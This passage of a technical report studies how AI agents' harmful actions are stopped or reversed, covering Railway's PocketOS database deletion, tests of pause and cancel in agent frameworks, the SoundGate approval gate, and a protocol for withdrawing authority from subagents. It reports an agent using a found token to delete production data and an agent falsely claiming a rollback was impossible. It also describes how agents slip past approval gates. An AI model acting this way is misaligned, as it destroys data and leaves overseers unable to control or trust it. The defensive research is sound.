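Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, takes data out of use immediately but destroys it only later. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the company's version for volumes, which works roughly like this:

1. The software marks the volume with a deletion date 48 hours away and emails the administrators. It doesn't touch the data.
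2. It hides the volume from normal use. People can no longer browse its files or attach it to a service.
3. It retains the data while a background process waits for someone to cancel. If someone does, the process clears the deletion date and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels within 48 hours, it purges the volume, destroying the data on disk and then cleaning up the records.

If the background process fails, it clears the deletion date and reports the error, so the data should stay in place.

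A delayed deletion takes the database offline at once but doesn't commit the destruction of the data until the purge. Going offline can be disastrous for a business, but it is reversible. Restoring the database within the 48 hours before the purge brings back access to the data and aborts its destruction.

The purge uses a recursive command in the ZFS file system, which removes a volume's snapshots along with the volume. That is probably why it deletes the backups too. Railway warns about this only in a list of caveats at the end of *Backups*, its guide to the feature.

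Delayed deletion can also confuse anyone checking whether a deletion worked. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, alfer-svg complained that the API had twice reported success while the volume stayed on the list. The volume was probably in its 48-hour hold. An agent that saw the same thing might conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful method.

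### The route without a delay

Railway introduced a hold for deleted projects in March 2025 (*Changelog #0230*) and later extended it to volumes. Both holds applied to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. For a destructive change, the dashboard also checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a second login factor if they had set one up.

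The agent's API call skipped all of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run authenticated requests immediately and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay.

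Code in Abdelwahab's earlier post suggests how a route can be missed. The function that deletes volumes acts immediately unless the request specifies a delay and includes both a user and a record of the planned change. Whether or not the agent's call went through this function, it would be safer to delay every deletion by default, because deletions through a forgotten route would still be delayed by 48 hours.

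Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same call and asked for help in a forum thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that this one was permanent. The volume may have been recoverable, since Railway says it keeps offsite copies whether or not a customer has set up backups.

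Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API call the same 48-hour delay, which it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also began delaying the deletion of the backups. Other ways to destroy the same data remain:

| Action | Before the incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a project in the dashboard | 48-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
| Delete a volume in the dashboard | 48-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
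| Delete a volume through the API | Immediate | 48-hour delay |
| Wipe a volume but keep it | Immediate | Immediate |
| Delete tables with a database command | Immediate | Immediate |

Another business ran into the case in the last row in May. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the owner asked Railway to recover bookings and financial records as it had for PocketOS. The owner was told that the volume was intact and that Railway could not reverse a command run inside the database. An agent with the database password can bypass the 48-hour delay by running the same kind of command.

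Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but conceded that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion. But these limits only restrict which systems a token can reach, and Crane wanted a token that could change domains and do nothing else.

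Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server that offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent connected to this server could still find a token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, if someone had left one on the machine. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### What restoration requires

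Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives somewhere the agent's credentials don't reach. PocketOS's volume backups didn't survive, because the call that deleted the database also deleted them. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Abdelwahab says the deletion made backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, PocketOS depended on a copy that Crane didn't know he could use.

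In its guide to the Postgres database, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents, as protection against the deletion of a volume. Customers should keep these dumps in an account for which the agent has no token. The PocketOS agent could still have reached a dump in another Railway project, because its token covered the whole account.

The copy also has to last until someone notices the loss. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. It would be too short for a company that closes at weekends, because if an agent deletes a volume at 5 PM on Friday, the purge begins at 5 PM on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. Rarely used data is also at risk, because people may take longer to miss it. If they take a week on average to notice that an archive is missing, the constant-rate model used earlier for held emails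 implies that they would notice only about 25% of mistaken deletions within 48 hours.

Damage that is harder to notice needs an even longer window. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent corrupts some customer records and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains the corrupted records. The newest clean copy is then a weekly one, taken as much as seven days before the error.

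Finally, someone has to be able to carry out the restore. Crane could not access Railway's disaster backups himself. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Crane and Cooper were in contact. Nearly all of the two days therefore passed before the successful restore, while Crane tried to find out whether anyone could do it.

The new API delay lets customers reverse a deletion themselves, but they have to know how. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a team that accidentally deleted a volume with a development database in the summer of 2026 and noticed within the 48-hour delay. They tried to reattach it with Railway's command-line tool, which reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and they lost the data. They should have used the restoration link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.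 An agent told to repair its own mistake could easily try the same thing and report that it had worked.

### Data written after the backup

Restoring a backup brings back the database as it was when the backup was made, so anything written between the backup and the deletion is lost. With daily backups, this is up to 24 hours of data, or 12 hours on average if the deletion is equally likely at any time. PocketOS initially lost three months of data. Cancelling a delayed deletion avoids this loss because the volume comes back as it was at the moment of deletion.

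Business also continues while the database is missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records.

Suppose the rental companies take ten bookings an hour around the clock. Restoring a backup made 12 hours before the deletion loses 120 bookings. If the restore takes 48 hours, staff have to record another 480 elsewhere and enter them later. If someone cancels a delayed deletion after 30 minutes, the companies keep all their earlier bookings and staff have only five to enter later.

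PocketOS ran on the old backup until Railway recovered the rest of its data. Any bookings that customers entered over the weekend would have been in one copy of the database, and the previous three months of data in another. Restoring the second copy over the first would have erased the weekend's bookings. Railway's procedure for restoring a backup reduces this risk by mounting the backup as a new volume and keeping the old one, so staff can compare the two and copy entries across.

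A restored database may also not match systems that nobody rolled back. Companies that had signed up with PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the old backup, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the discrepancies to take weeks to sort out.

### Replit and the lost television edit

In the Replit incident of July 2025, the obstacle to recovery was the agent's false claim to Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. A Replit spokesperson said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" this and that saved checkpoints reversed the deletion. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. At PocketOS, the dashboard also wrongly made backups look unavailable. In both cases, a customer who believed the false information might have given up on data that still existed.

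Sometimes there is no usable backup. A production company lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, from its server, and the backup had failed. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted the edit. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. The edit would have been just as hard to recover if an agent had deleted it. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere slipped from November to 2027. A trial restore while the edit still existed could have exposed the faulty backup in time to make another copy.

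## Six agent frameworks tested on pause, cancel and timeout

PocketOS would not have needed a backup if its agent had needed approval to delete anything. Developers usually get an approval step from an *agent framework*, a software library that runs the agent's loop and includes functions to pause a run, resume it, cancel it or end it at a deadline. In July 2026, Khan tested these functions in six open-source frameworks. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, and most had other faults.

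### Four guarantees

Khan starts from what an operator would reasonably expect:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect.

All four apply at the commit point. A tool may keep computing after a cancellation, as long as it doesn't then send the email or capture the payment. If it does either, that is a *late effect*, meaning an effect that occurs after the operator has learned that the agent is paused, cancelled or timed out.

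No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers the guarantees from function names and documentation, such as LangGraph's description of its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution". A DZone guide describes the same kind of pause with the words "Nothing happens until a decision is made". The study therefore measures a gap between what operators are likely to assume and what they get. Khan leaves it to the frameworks' developers to decide whether each gap is a bug or a design choice.

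### Tests without a model

Each test is a very small program that replaces the model with ordinary functions, because Khan was testing how the framework carries out a plan, regardless of who wrote it. Where a real tool would send an email, the test function adds a line to a log. Khan defined failure in advance, then checked whether the line appeared during the pause, after the cancellation or twice. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

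| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resumption | Late effect after cancellation | Late effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for blocking tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for blocking tools | Yes |
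| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for blocking tools | No |
| CrewAI | Not comparable | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The other frameworks schedule parallel work in quite different ways, so the results in the first column can't all come from one copied programming mistake.

### An action beside the approval

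Suppose the launch agent runs on LangGraph. One branch of its workflow asks the operator to approve a press announcement while another sends the invitations. LangGraph pauses the announcement branch, but the invitations still go out. If the operator notices the wrong date only when asked for approval, rejecting the announcement is too late to stop the invitation emails.

Faster operators wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the code that could deliver their decision. Khan demonstrated this with a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection, and found the same result with pauses of every length from zero to two seconds.

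It's fair to object that nobody asked for approval of the invitations. Khan argues only that an irreversible action with an approval attached should wait for a person, not that one branch should always wait for another. The failure matters most to an operator who thinks the pause covers the whole run, a belief the documentation's wording encourages.

Khan leaves CrewAI out of the count because, in the version tested, its human-input feature asks for feedback after a tool has run. CrewAI has no earlier approval step that an action could bypass.

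### A repeated action on resumption

When an operator answers a LangGraph approval request, the framework runs the paused step again from the beginning. If that step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the order, the customer pays twice. LangGraph's documentation includes a warning about this. A developer can prevent the second charge by charging the card in a separate, earlier step, because LangGraph doesn't repeat steps that finished before the pause.

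Three frameworks passed this test because they keep a record of completed work. The pass for LlamaIndex Workflows covers only finished steps. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up study published in August, points out that LlamaIndex replays the earlier part of a step that is waiting for an event, and that its documentation tells developers to make that part safe to repeat.

The follow-up also fills the gap in the table for CrewAI. When Khan crashed a CrewAI 1.15.2 workflow and restored it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, the workflow repeated actions it had already completed, contrary to CrewAI's documentation.

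### An action after a cancellation or timeout

Whether a cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function when it pauses to wait for something, but it can't interrupt a blocking function that runs on a separate thread. That thread keeps running after the framework reports the cancellation, so it can still send an email, for example. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools keep running, because the language has no way to interrupt them. An operator who presses cancel can't see which kind of tool is running.

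According to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, Eino, a framework outside the study, lets the caller choose whether to cancel immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls have finished. Waiting for the tool calls lets their actions take effect, but the operator knows that they did.

Timeouts fail in much the same way, and a false report of a timeout can do further damage, because someone who reads that a payment timed out may well try it again. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action took effect after that deadline. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished, then reported a timeout.

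The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem because it does not let developers attach its timeout to a blocking tool. This is less convenient, but developers learn about the limit while writing the program. LlamaIndex also passed, although Khan found a public bug report from a user whose handler ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

### A thousand random workflows

The small hand-written tests could have used unusual arrangements of steps, so Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight steps. Each had one approval step in a random position and one to three steps with an outside effect.

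| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph works in rounds called supersteps. It starts every step that is ready and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next round. An approval request prevents the next round from starting but doesn't stop the steps in the current one. A developer can therefore predict the leak from the workflow diagram, because it doesn't depend on timing.

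In the launch example, suppose the second round contains the approval request, the invitations and the video render. The third contains the announcement, which depends on the approval, and the video upload, which depends only on the render. During the pause the invitations go out, while the announcement and the upload wait.

The 331 actions in later rounds are less safe than the zero makes them look, because the pause delays them without making them depend on the operator's answer. If the operator rejects the announcement, the upload would presumably still go ahead when the run resumes, unless the developer has made a rejection end the whole run. Developers can reliably prevent this by putting every action that needs approval behind the approval step. The experiment covered only LangGraph, and only workflows whose branches never rejoin, so the rule about rounds may not apply to other designs.

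### How often models propose the risky plan

In many agents, the model decides which actions run together by making several tool calls in one turn. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each. Every task involved one consequential tool, such as a money transfer tool, and two harmless tools that only look things up. The risky pattern was combining the consequential call with a harmless one in the same turn. In a second experiment, Khan ran four models in a real LangGraph workflow on the three tasks that had produced this pattern most often.

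| Model | Risky pattern, ten tasks | Actions during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o produced the pattern in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, whereas Claude produced it in 34 of 100 runs of the transfer task.

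The service used to reach a model also affected the results. Khan first tested the Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many models, and measured rates near zero. But the models never combined tool calls over that route, even when every call was harmless, so the low rates don't show that the models were cautious. The table gives later measurements over other routes.

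An action went through during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 live runs. The action took effect every time a model proposed the risky pattern, because Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had come directly before the action, the action would have waited, as 363 others did. The 215 leaks therefore mostly measure how often models proposed the pattern on three tasks chosen to produce it. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

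The rate was much lower on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a benchmark where a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. Of these turns, 71 included a call that changed something, and none of those 71 also included a lookup. Claude always made its changes one at a time, while GPT-4o made two or more at once in 9 of its 52 turns with changes.

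The models seem to have acted one step at a time because of how the tasks were structured, not out of caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not rare. In τ-bench itself, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A product launch consists almost entirely of independent actions, so its operator shouldn't count on the model to issue them one by one.

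Public bug reports add some support. Khan found 13 that directly describe one of these failures: six of repeated work, five of parallel approvals and two of cancellation. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. That failure could be rare, or people may not notice it, because an operator who rejects one action has little reason to check whether another has already happened.

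### Temporal fixes only the repetition

People often advise developers who run into these problems to move to a *durable-execution engine*, which records the result of every completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine, with automatic retries switched off so that they couldn't cause additional repeats.

Temporal did prevent the repetition. Khan shut down the program running the workflow and had a new one replay the workflow's whole history. The replay used the recorded result of the completed action instead of performing the action again.

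The other failures remained. A parallel action took effect while the workflow was waiting for a decision. A blocking action took effect after a cancellation unless it sent heartbeats, the regular signals that let Temporal deliver a cancellation to it. An action that overran its deadline took effect after Temporal reported the timeout. Temporal documents how it handles cancellations and timeouts, and it never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. An operator who adopts Temporal to stop duplicate payments will still need another way to stop payments that go through after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

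### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel steps has three options when one action needs approval. It can make every other action in the round wait, which gives up the benefit of running them in parallel. It can let the others through, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can have something outside the schedule check each action just before it takes effect, as Khan's program SoundGate does.

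Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a mark showing whether the action needs approval, and an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same if the same action comes round again. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
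4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if it receives a release. If the launch agent's invitations need approval, SoundGate holds them whichever branch they come from. If the operator cancels the run, a thread that is still working can prepare the invitations, but SoundGate won't release them.

In SoundGate, an action without an approval mark goes ahead even while another action waits for a decision. The invitations are held only if they have their own mark, so if a developer marks only the press announcement, the invitations will still go out.

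A key calculated from the exact text of a request works when a framework replays the same code, but not when a model rewords the request, as it may after a restore. A key that names the purpose, such as the refund for a particular order, is safer. SoundGate records a release before the tool acts. If the tool then crashes before sending an email, SoundGate treats the next attempt as a duplicate and the email never goes out. Missing an email is usually better than sending it twice, but the operator has to check with the mail service to find out whether it was sent.

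SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs let an action through when SoundGate was in place. Building it correctly took several attempts. In an early version, a tool could release a held action by resubmitting it without the approval mark, and a later approval could then release it a second time. Randomised tests exposed that fault, and a mathematical check of the design exposed another.

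SoundGate added little delay in tests. A check takes about 53 microseconds if SoundGate keeps its records in memory, and typically 7 to 11 milliseconds if it first saves each decision to disk, which is necessary for decisions to survive a crash. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, each lasting about 37 seconds, it released all 20 changes the model made, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. A person's approval would add seconds or minutes. Like Control Room, SoundGate fails closed, so tools must not act while it is down.

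It also can't recall anything it has released. Some payments have more than one commit point, as the video job does, because a shop first authorises the payment and later captures the money. Each stage needs its own key and check, and rejecting the capture leaves the authorisation in place.

### Complete mediation

SoundGate protects only the actions that pass through it. Full protection therefore requires *complete mediation*, which means that every action with an outside effect passes through the same checkpoint. The connecting code is short, at 22 lines for Python and 42 for JavaScript. Finding every tool that needs it is harder, and any tool the developer forgets runs unchecked.

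An agent can also act without using the tools its developer intended. The PocketOS agent sent its own request to Railway, so a check on a prepared "delete volume" tool would have missed it. In Khan's experiments, Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a framework passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, agents can also get around the gate that way.

The operating system can close many of these routes. Khan used Linux's controls to block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use instead of sending something unnoticed. Network rules don't cover shared files or memory that another program might act on, so Khan added restrictions for those. The restrictions blocked a test program on all three such channels, which it had been able to get through without them.

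The confined tests used actions that didn't need a real outside service. In a working deployment, a tool that can reach only SoundGate couldn't contact the mail provider, even after SoundGate released the email. A trusted program outside the restrictions would presumably have to send it, and the operator would have to protect that program too. SoundGate also can't control what happens after another provider takes over. It can refuse to release a cloud job, for example, but can't control what the job starts later.

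### What developers have changed

LangGraph's developers had acknowledged part of the problem before the study. One of them opened an issue reporting that a step with two pending approvals runs again after the operator has answered only one. The team closed three related bugs in January 2026 and merged a partial fix, but the general issue was still open in July.

In August, Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 had fixed two faults introduced in earlier releases but still repeated completed work after a crash. Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a step's result, then restarted it, and the step ran again. According to the documentation, successful steps don't rerun.

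LangGraph's approvals had two further faults in that version. If someone approved a request and then rejected it from the same saved point, LangGraph ignored the rejection and returned the outcome of the approval. If several processes resumed the same approval at once, each could carry out the action, so ten servers that picked up one click on "approve" could send the same payment ten times.

Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that a crash can lead to a repeated action even under "sync", the framework's most careful setting for saving progress. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, says "sync" writes every checkpoint before the run continues. According to Khan, though, it doesn't guarantee the order in which LangGraph saves a step's result and the checkpoint that replaces it, so the action can repeat if the crash comes between the two saves. Several other developers reproduced the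 repeat, and by July there were three proposed fixes.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares newer releases and shows that stopping work already under way still depends mostly on the tool's cooperation. Version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they wait for something, but doesn't stop tools that block. When LangGraph 1.2.16 cancels a run, a tool call may already have started. The comparison used documentation and released code and did not repeat Khan's tests, so these versions may still let parallel actions through while an approval is pending.

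CrewAI 1.15.28 does let developers require approval before an action, by building an approval step into a hook, a function that runs before each tool call. But most errors in the hook let the call go ahead, so a broken approval step could let every call through without approval.

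## Work already handed to subagents and outside services

SoundGate can refuse an action before it takes effect, but by the time an operator tries to stop an agent, it may have handed work to programs that can continue without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token and checks that its process has exited. Each step appears to succeed, but the message is still in the queue, and a worker program on another machine reads it and completes the reservation.

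Shutting down the worker as well would prevent this, but the worker also works under a second authorisation, which nobody has withdrawn. The operator needs to stop everything that depends on the first authorisation while leaving the rest running.

### What outlives the parent agent

A *carrier* is anything that can still cause an effect after the agent stops. One kind is an orphaned subagent, which keeps running after its parent has stopped. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model directs up to four subagents at once, each on its own virtual machine. The manager can cancel a running subagent only when it revises its plan, which it does mainly after another subagent finishes. It can make at most ten changes to the plan, and each cancellation counts as one. If someone killed the manager's process, it could no longer cancel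 the subagents, which would presumably carry on with their last instructions unless other software shut down their machines.

Other carriers don't need a model at all. For each kind, Zhu and Wang set out what evidence would show that it can do nothing more:

| Carrier | Why it outlives the agent | Evidence that it can do nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent or remote task | It runs in its own process, often on another machine | It has ended, and so has everything it started |
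| Delegated credential | Another program can use it, or use a credential derived from it | The issuer and the services reject it and all its derivatives |
| Queued message | The queue keeps its own copy | The queue's readers refuse it, or have finished with it |
| Scheduled job | A clock starts it, not the agent | The scheduler has disabled it and accounted for runs already started |
| Reservation | The provider may complete it without checking permission again | The provider has completed or released it |

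Revoking an agent's token may not stop all the work the agent has already handed off. A cloud platform might check the token only when it accepts the video job. The agent may also have used the token to obtain a second one for a subagent, and revoking the first doesn't necessarily disable the second.

### Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, so the protocol's rules on cancellation affect many agents.

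When an agent asks for something slow, such as a video render, the server that provides the tool can return a task ID instead of a result. The agent's software can use the ID to check on the task or request its cancellation. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working and may even finish normally.

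The agent's software may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking whether the task stopped. Software that follows the standard exactly could therefore discard the task ID while the work is still running.

The Tasks extension has commands to check, update and cancel a task, but none to list tasks. If the parent agent crashes before saving its task IDs, an operator can't use these commands to find out what is still running. The standard recommends saving the IDs to storage that survives a crash, but doesn't require it.

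### Cancellation between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for messages between agents, which may belong to different companies. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancellation request will try to cancel the task but may fail, for example because the task has already finished or the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task's updated state, or an error if it is too late to cancel. Unlike the MCP extension, A2A has a command for listing tasks.

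A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but it limits what a parent agent can find out. Suppose the booking subagent asks a travel company's agent to arrange a car, and that agent asks a taxi firm's agent. The booking subagent can cancel the task it gave the travel company, but it may never learn that the travel company's agent also gave a task to the taxi firm. The specification's description of the cancel command doesn't mention work that the receiving agent has passed on.

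Zhu and Wang defend both standards for not guaranteeing cancellation. Remote work may already have passed its commit point, so no standard could guarantee that it will be cancelled. The mistake is treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

Products built around such handoffs differ in how much they tell the caller. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the company's A2A cancel command, a caller should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. This covers only updates, so a caller who hears nothing can't tell whether the work has stopped. The defence company Anduril gives callers more information. According to its *Cancel task*, a task that hasn't reached an agent is cancelled at once. Once a task has reached an agent, that agent decides whether it can cancel, and it must report either the cancellation or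 a refusal with an explanation.

The documentation for Agno, a framework for building agents and teams of agents, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the request but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. The warning appears for both teams (*Cancel Team Task*) and single agents (*Cancel Agent Task*). Someone who stops an Agno team could therefore see "canceled" while one of its members is still working. The documentation doesn't indicate how often this happens.

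### How to withdraw an authorisation

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that would give the operator better reason to believe that the work has stopped. Its goal is *quiescence*, meaning that a withdrawn authorisation can have no further effect. Quiescence applies to one authorisation, so programs can keep running as long as they no longer depend on it.

Suppose a launch agent and its drafting, web and booking subagents all act under a launch authorisation. The agent also puts messages in a queue for a shared worker called the mailer, which sends the company's newsletter under a separate authorisation. Three of the agent's queued messages haven't been sent: an invitation, a notice of new office hours and a discount code. The mailer has already collected the first two. At 10:00:00, the operator withdraws the launch authorisation. This example assumes for now that every service supports the protocol.

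A central ledger marks version 1 of the launch authorisation as retired. In the same operation, it freezes a list of the services to check and the messages in transit between them. Doing both at once prevents a message from being sent after the ledger retires the authorisation but before it freezes the list.

From that moment, the ledger no longer issues, delegates or extends any permission under version 1. For example, the booking subagent can't start a helper with launch permissions. But it can still use the permission it already has, because the studio hasn't yet been told about the withdrawal.

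Every service where an effect could occur installs a *fence*, a rule to refuse any action under the retired version. The website's host installs its fence at 10:00:06, so it refuses when the web subagent tries to publish the launch page at 10:00:12. The studio accepts the booking subagent's reservation at 10:00:04 and installs its fence at 10:00:10, so the reservation stands. The studio must then issue a receipt that identifies the reservation and shows it was accepted before the fence. Both times come from the studio's own log, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines.

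**Account for carriers and messages.** Every carrier that depended on the launch authorisation must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects, committed its effect before a fence, or moved to another valid authorisation. Messages in transit need a separate check. The queue might report that it is empty because it has just sent the discount code, while the mailer reports that it has no such message because the code hasn't arrived. Both reports would be true, and the code could still go out. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique ID and requires

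IDs sent = IDs on the frozen list = IDs accounted for

A message is accounted for once its recipient has accepted it, a fence has refused it or an enforced deadline has passed. If the recipient accepts it, the resulting work becomes another carrier to check. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a record that counted the invitation twice and missed the discount code would still add up to three.

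Each service signs a report on its fence, its carriers and its messages. A verifier combines the reports and issues a certificate only if they all concern the same withdrawal and nothing is missing. The reports can arrive in any order and may include duplicates, but two conflicting reports from the same service prevent certification.

### Work with an independent authorisation

The mailer has to keep sending the newsletter, so the protocol can't shut down everything the launch agent used. It also can't exempt the mailer entirely, because a subagent could then keep using the withdrawn authorisation by passing its work through the mailer.

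For each piece of work, the protocol records every smallest set of authorisations that would be enough to permit it, and which set it is actually using. The three messages have different records:

- The invitation needs {launch}.
- The office-hours notice needs either {launch} or {newsletter}, and is using {launch}.
- The discount code needs {launch, finance}, meaning both authorisations together.

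Only the notice can still go ahead, but it is currently using the launch authorisation and has to be moved to the newsletter authorisation. The mailer has to make a fresh check that the newsletter authorisation is current and permits this message, then make the switch in a single step. The switch can't change the message or widen its effects, such as by adding recipients. It also produces a receipt so that the verifier can tell a real change of authorisation from a new label. The discount code can't go ahead under the finance authorisation alone, because it always needed the launch authorisation too.

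The example then ends like this:

| Item | Situation at 10:00:00 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch agent | Running | Ended |
| Drafting subagent | Writing a local file | Ended |
| Web subagent | Preparing to publish the page | The host refuses the page, and the subagent ends |
| Booking subagent | Waiting for the studio | The reservation stands, with a receipt, and the subagent ends |
| Invitation | With the mailer | The mail service refuses it |
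| Office-hours notice | With the mailer | Goes out under the newsletter authorisation |
| Discount code | Between the queue and the mailer | The mailer refuses it on arrival |
| Mailer | Serving both authorisations | Continues with newsletter work |

The launch authorisation is now quiescent, but the company still has a studio booked for the wrong day because the protocol doesn't undo effects that committed before a fence. Someone has to cancel the booking separately, using an authorisation that is still valid.

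### Three verdicts

The verifier can reach one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means the reports are complete and the withdrawn authorisation can have no further effect at any of the listed services. *Not-Quiescent* means the verifier has found something specific that is still open. For instance, at 10:00:05 the mailer still holds the invitation and could send it if the mail service has no fence. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing or contradictory, such as when the studio doesn't respond.

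If the mailer still holds the invitation and the studio hasn't reported, the verdict is Not-Quiescent, because the invitation is still open regardless of what the studio reports. This verdict also gives the operator something definite to fix. An Indeterminate verdict calls for a different response, such as phoning the studio.

The verifier never changes either of these verdicts to Quiescent just because time has run out. An operator may therefore wait indefinitely for a certificate if one service is permanently offline. Zhu and Wang accept that risk to avoid certifying a stop that hasn't happened.

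### The 17 late-effect tests

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 tests. In the main comparison, a separate worker process schedules an effect, acknowledges a cancellation, and then attempts the effect anyway. The tests vary what the operator's side does in the meantime.

| What the tests cover | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late effect went through |
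| Authorisation retired, no fence | 1 | The late effect went through; Not-Quiescent |
| Authorisation retired and fence installed | 2 | The fence refused the effect; Quiescent |
| The same, after a restart or from a process with outdated information | 2 | The fence refused the effect; Quiescent |
| Work moved to an independent authorisation | 1 | The work continued; Quiescent |
| Two effects committed before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; Quiescent |
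| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Not-Quiescent |
| A service with no evidence or no fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated certificate requests and invalid permissions or records | 4 | The software handled all four as designed |

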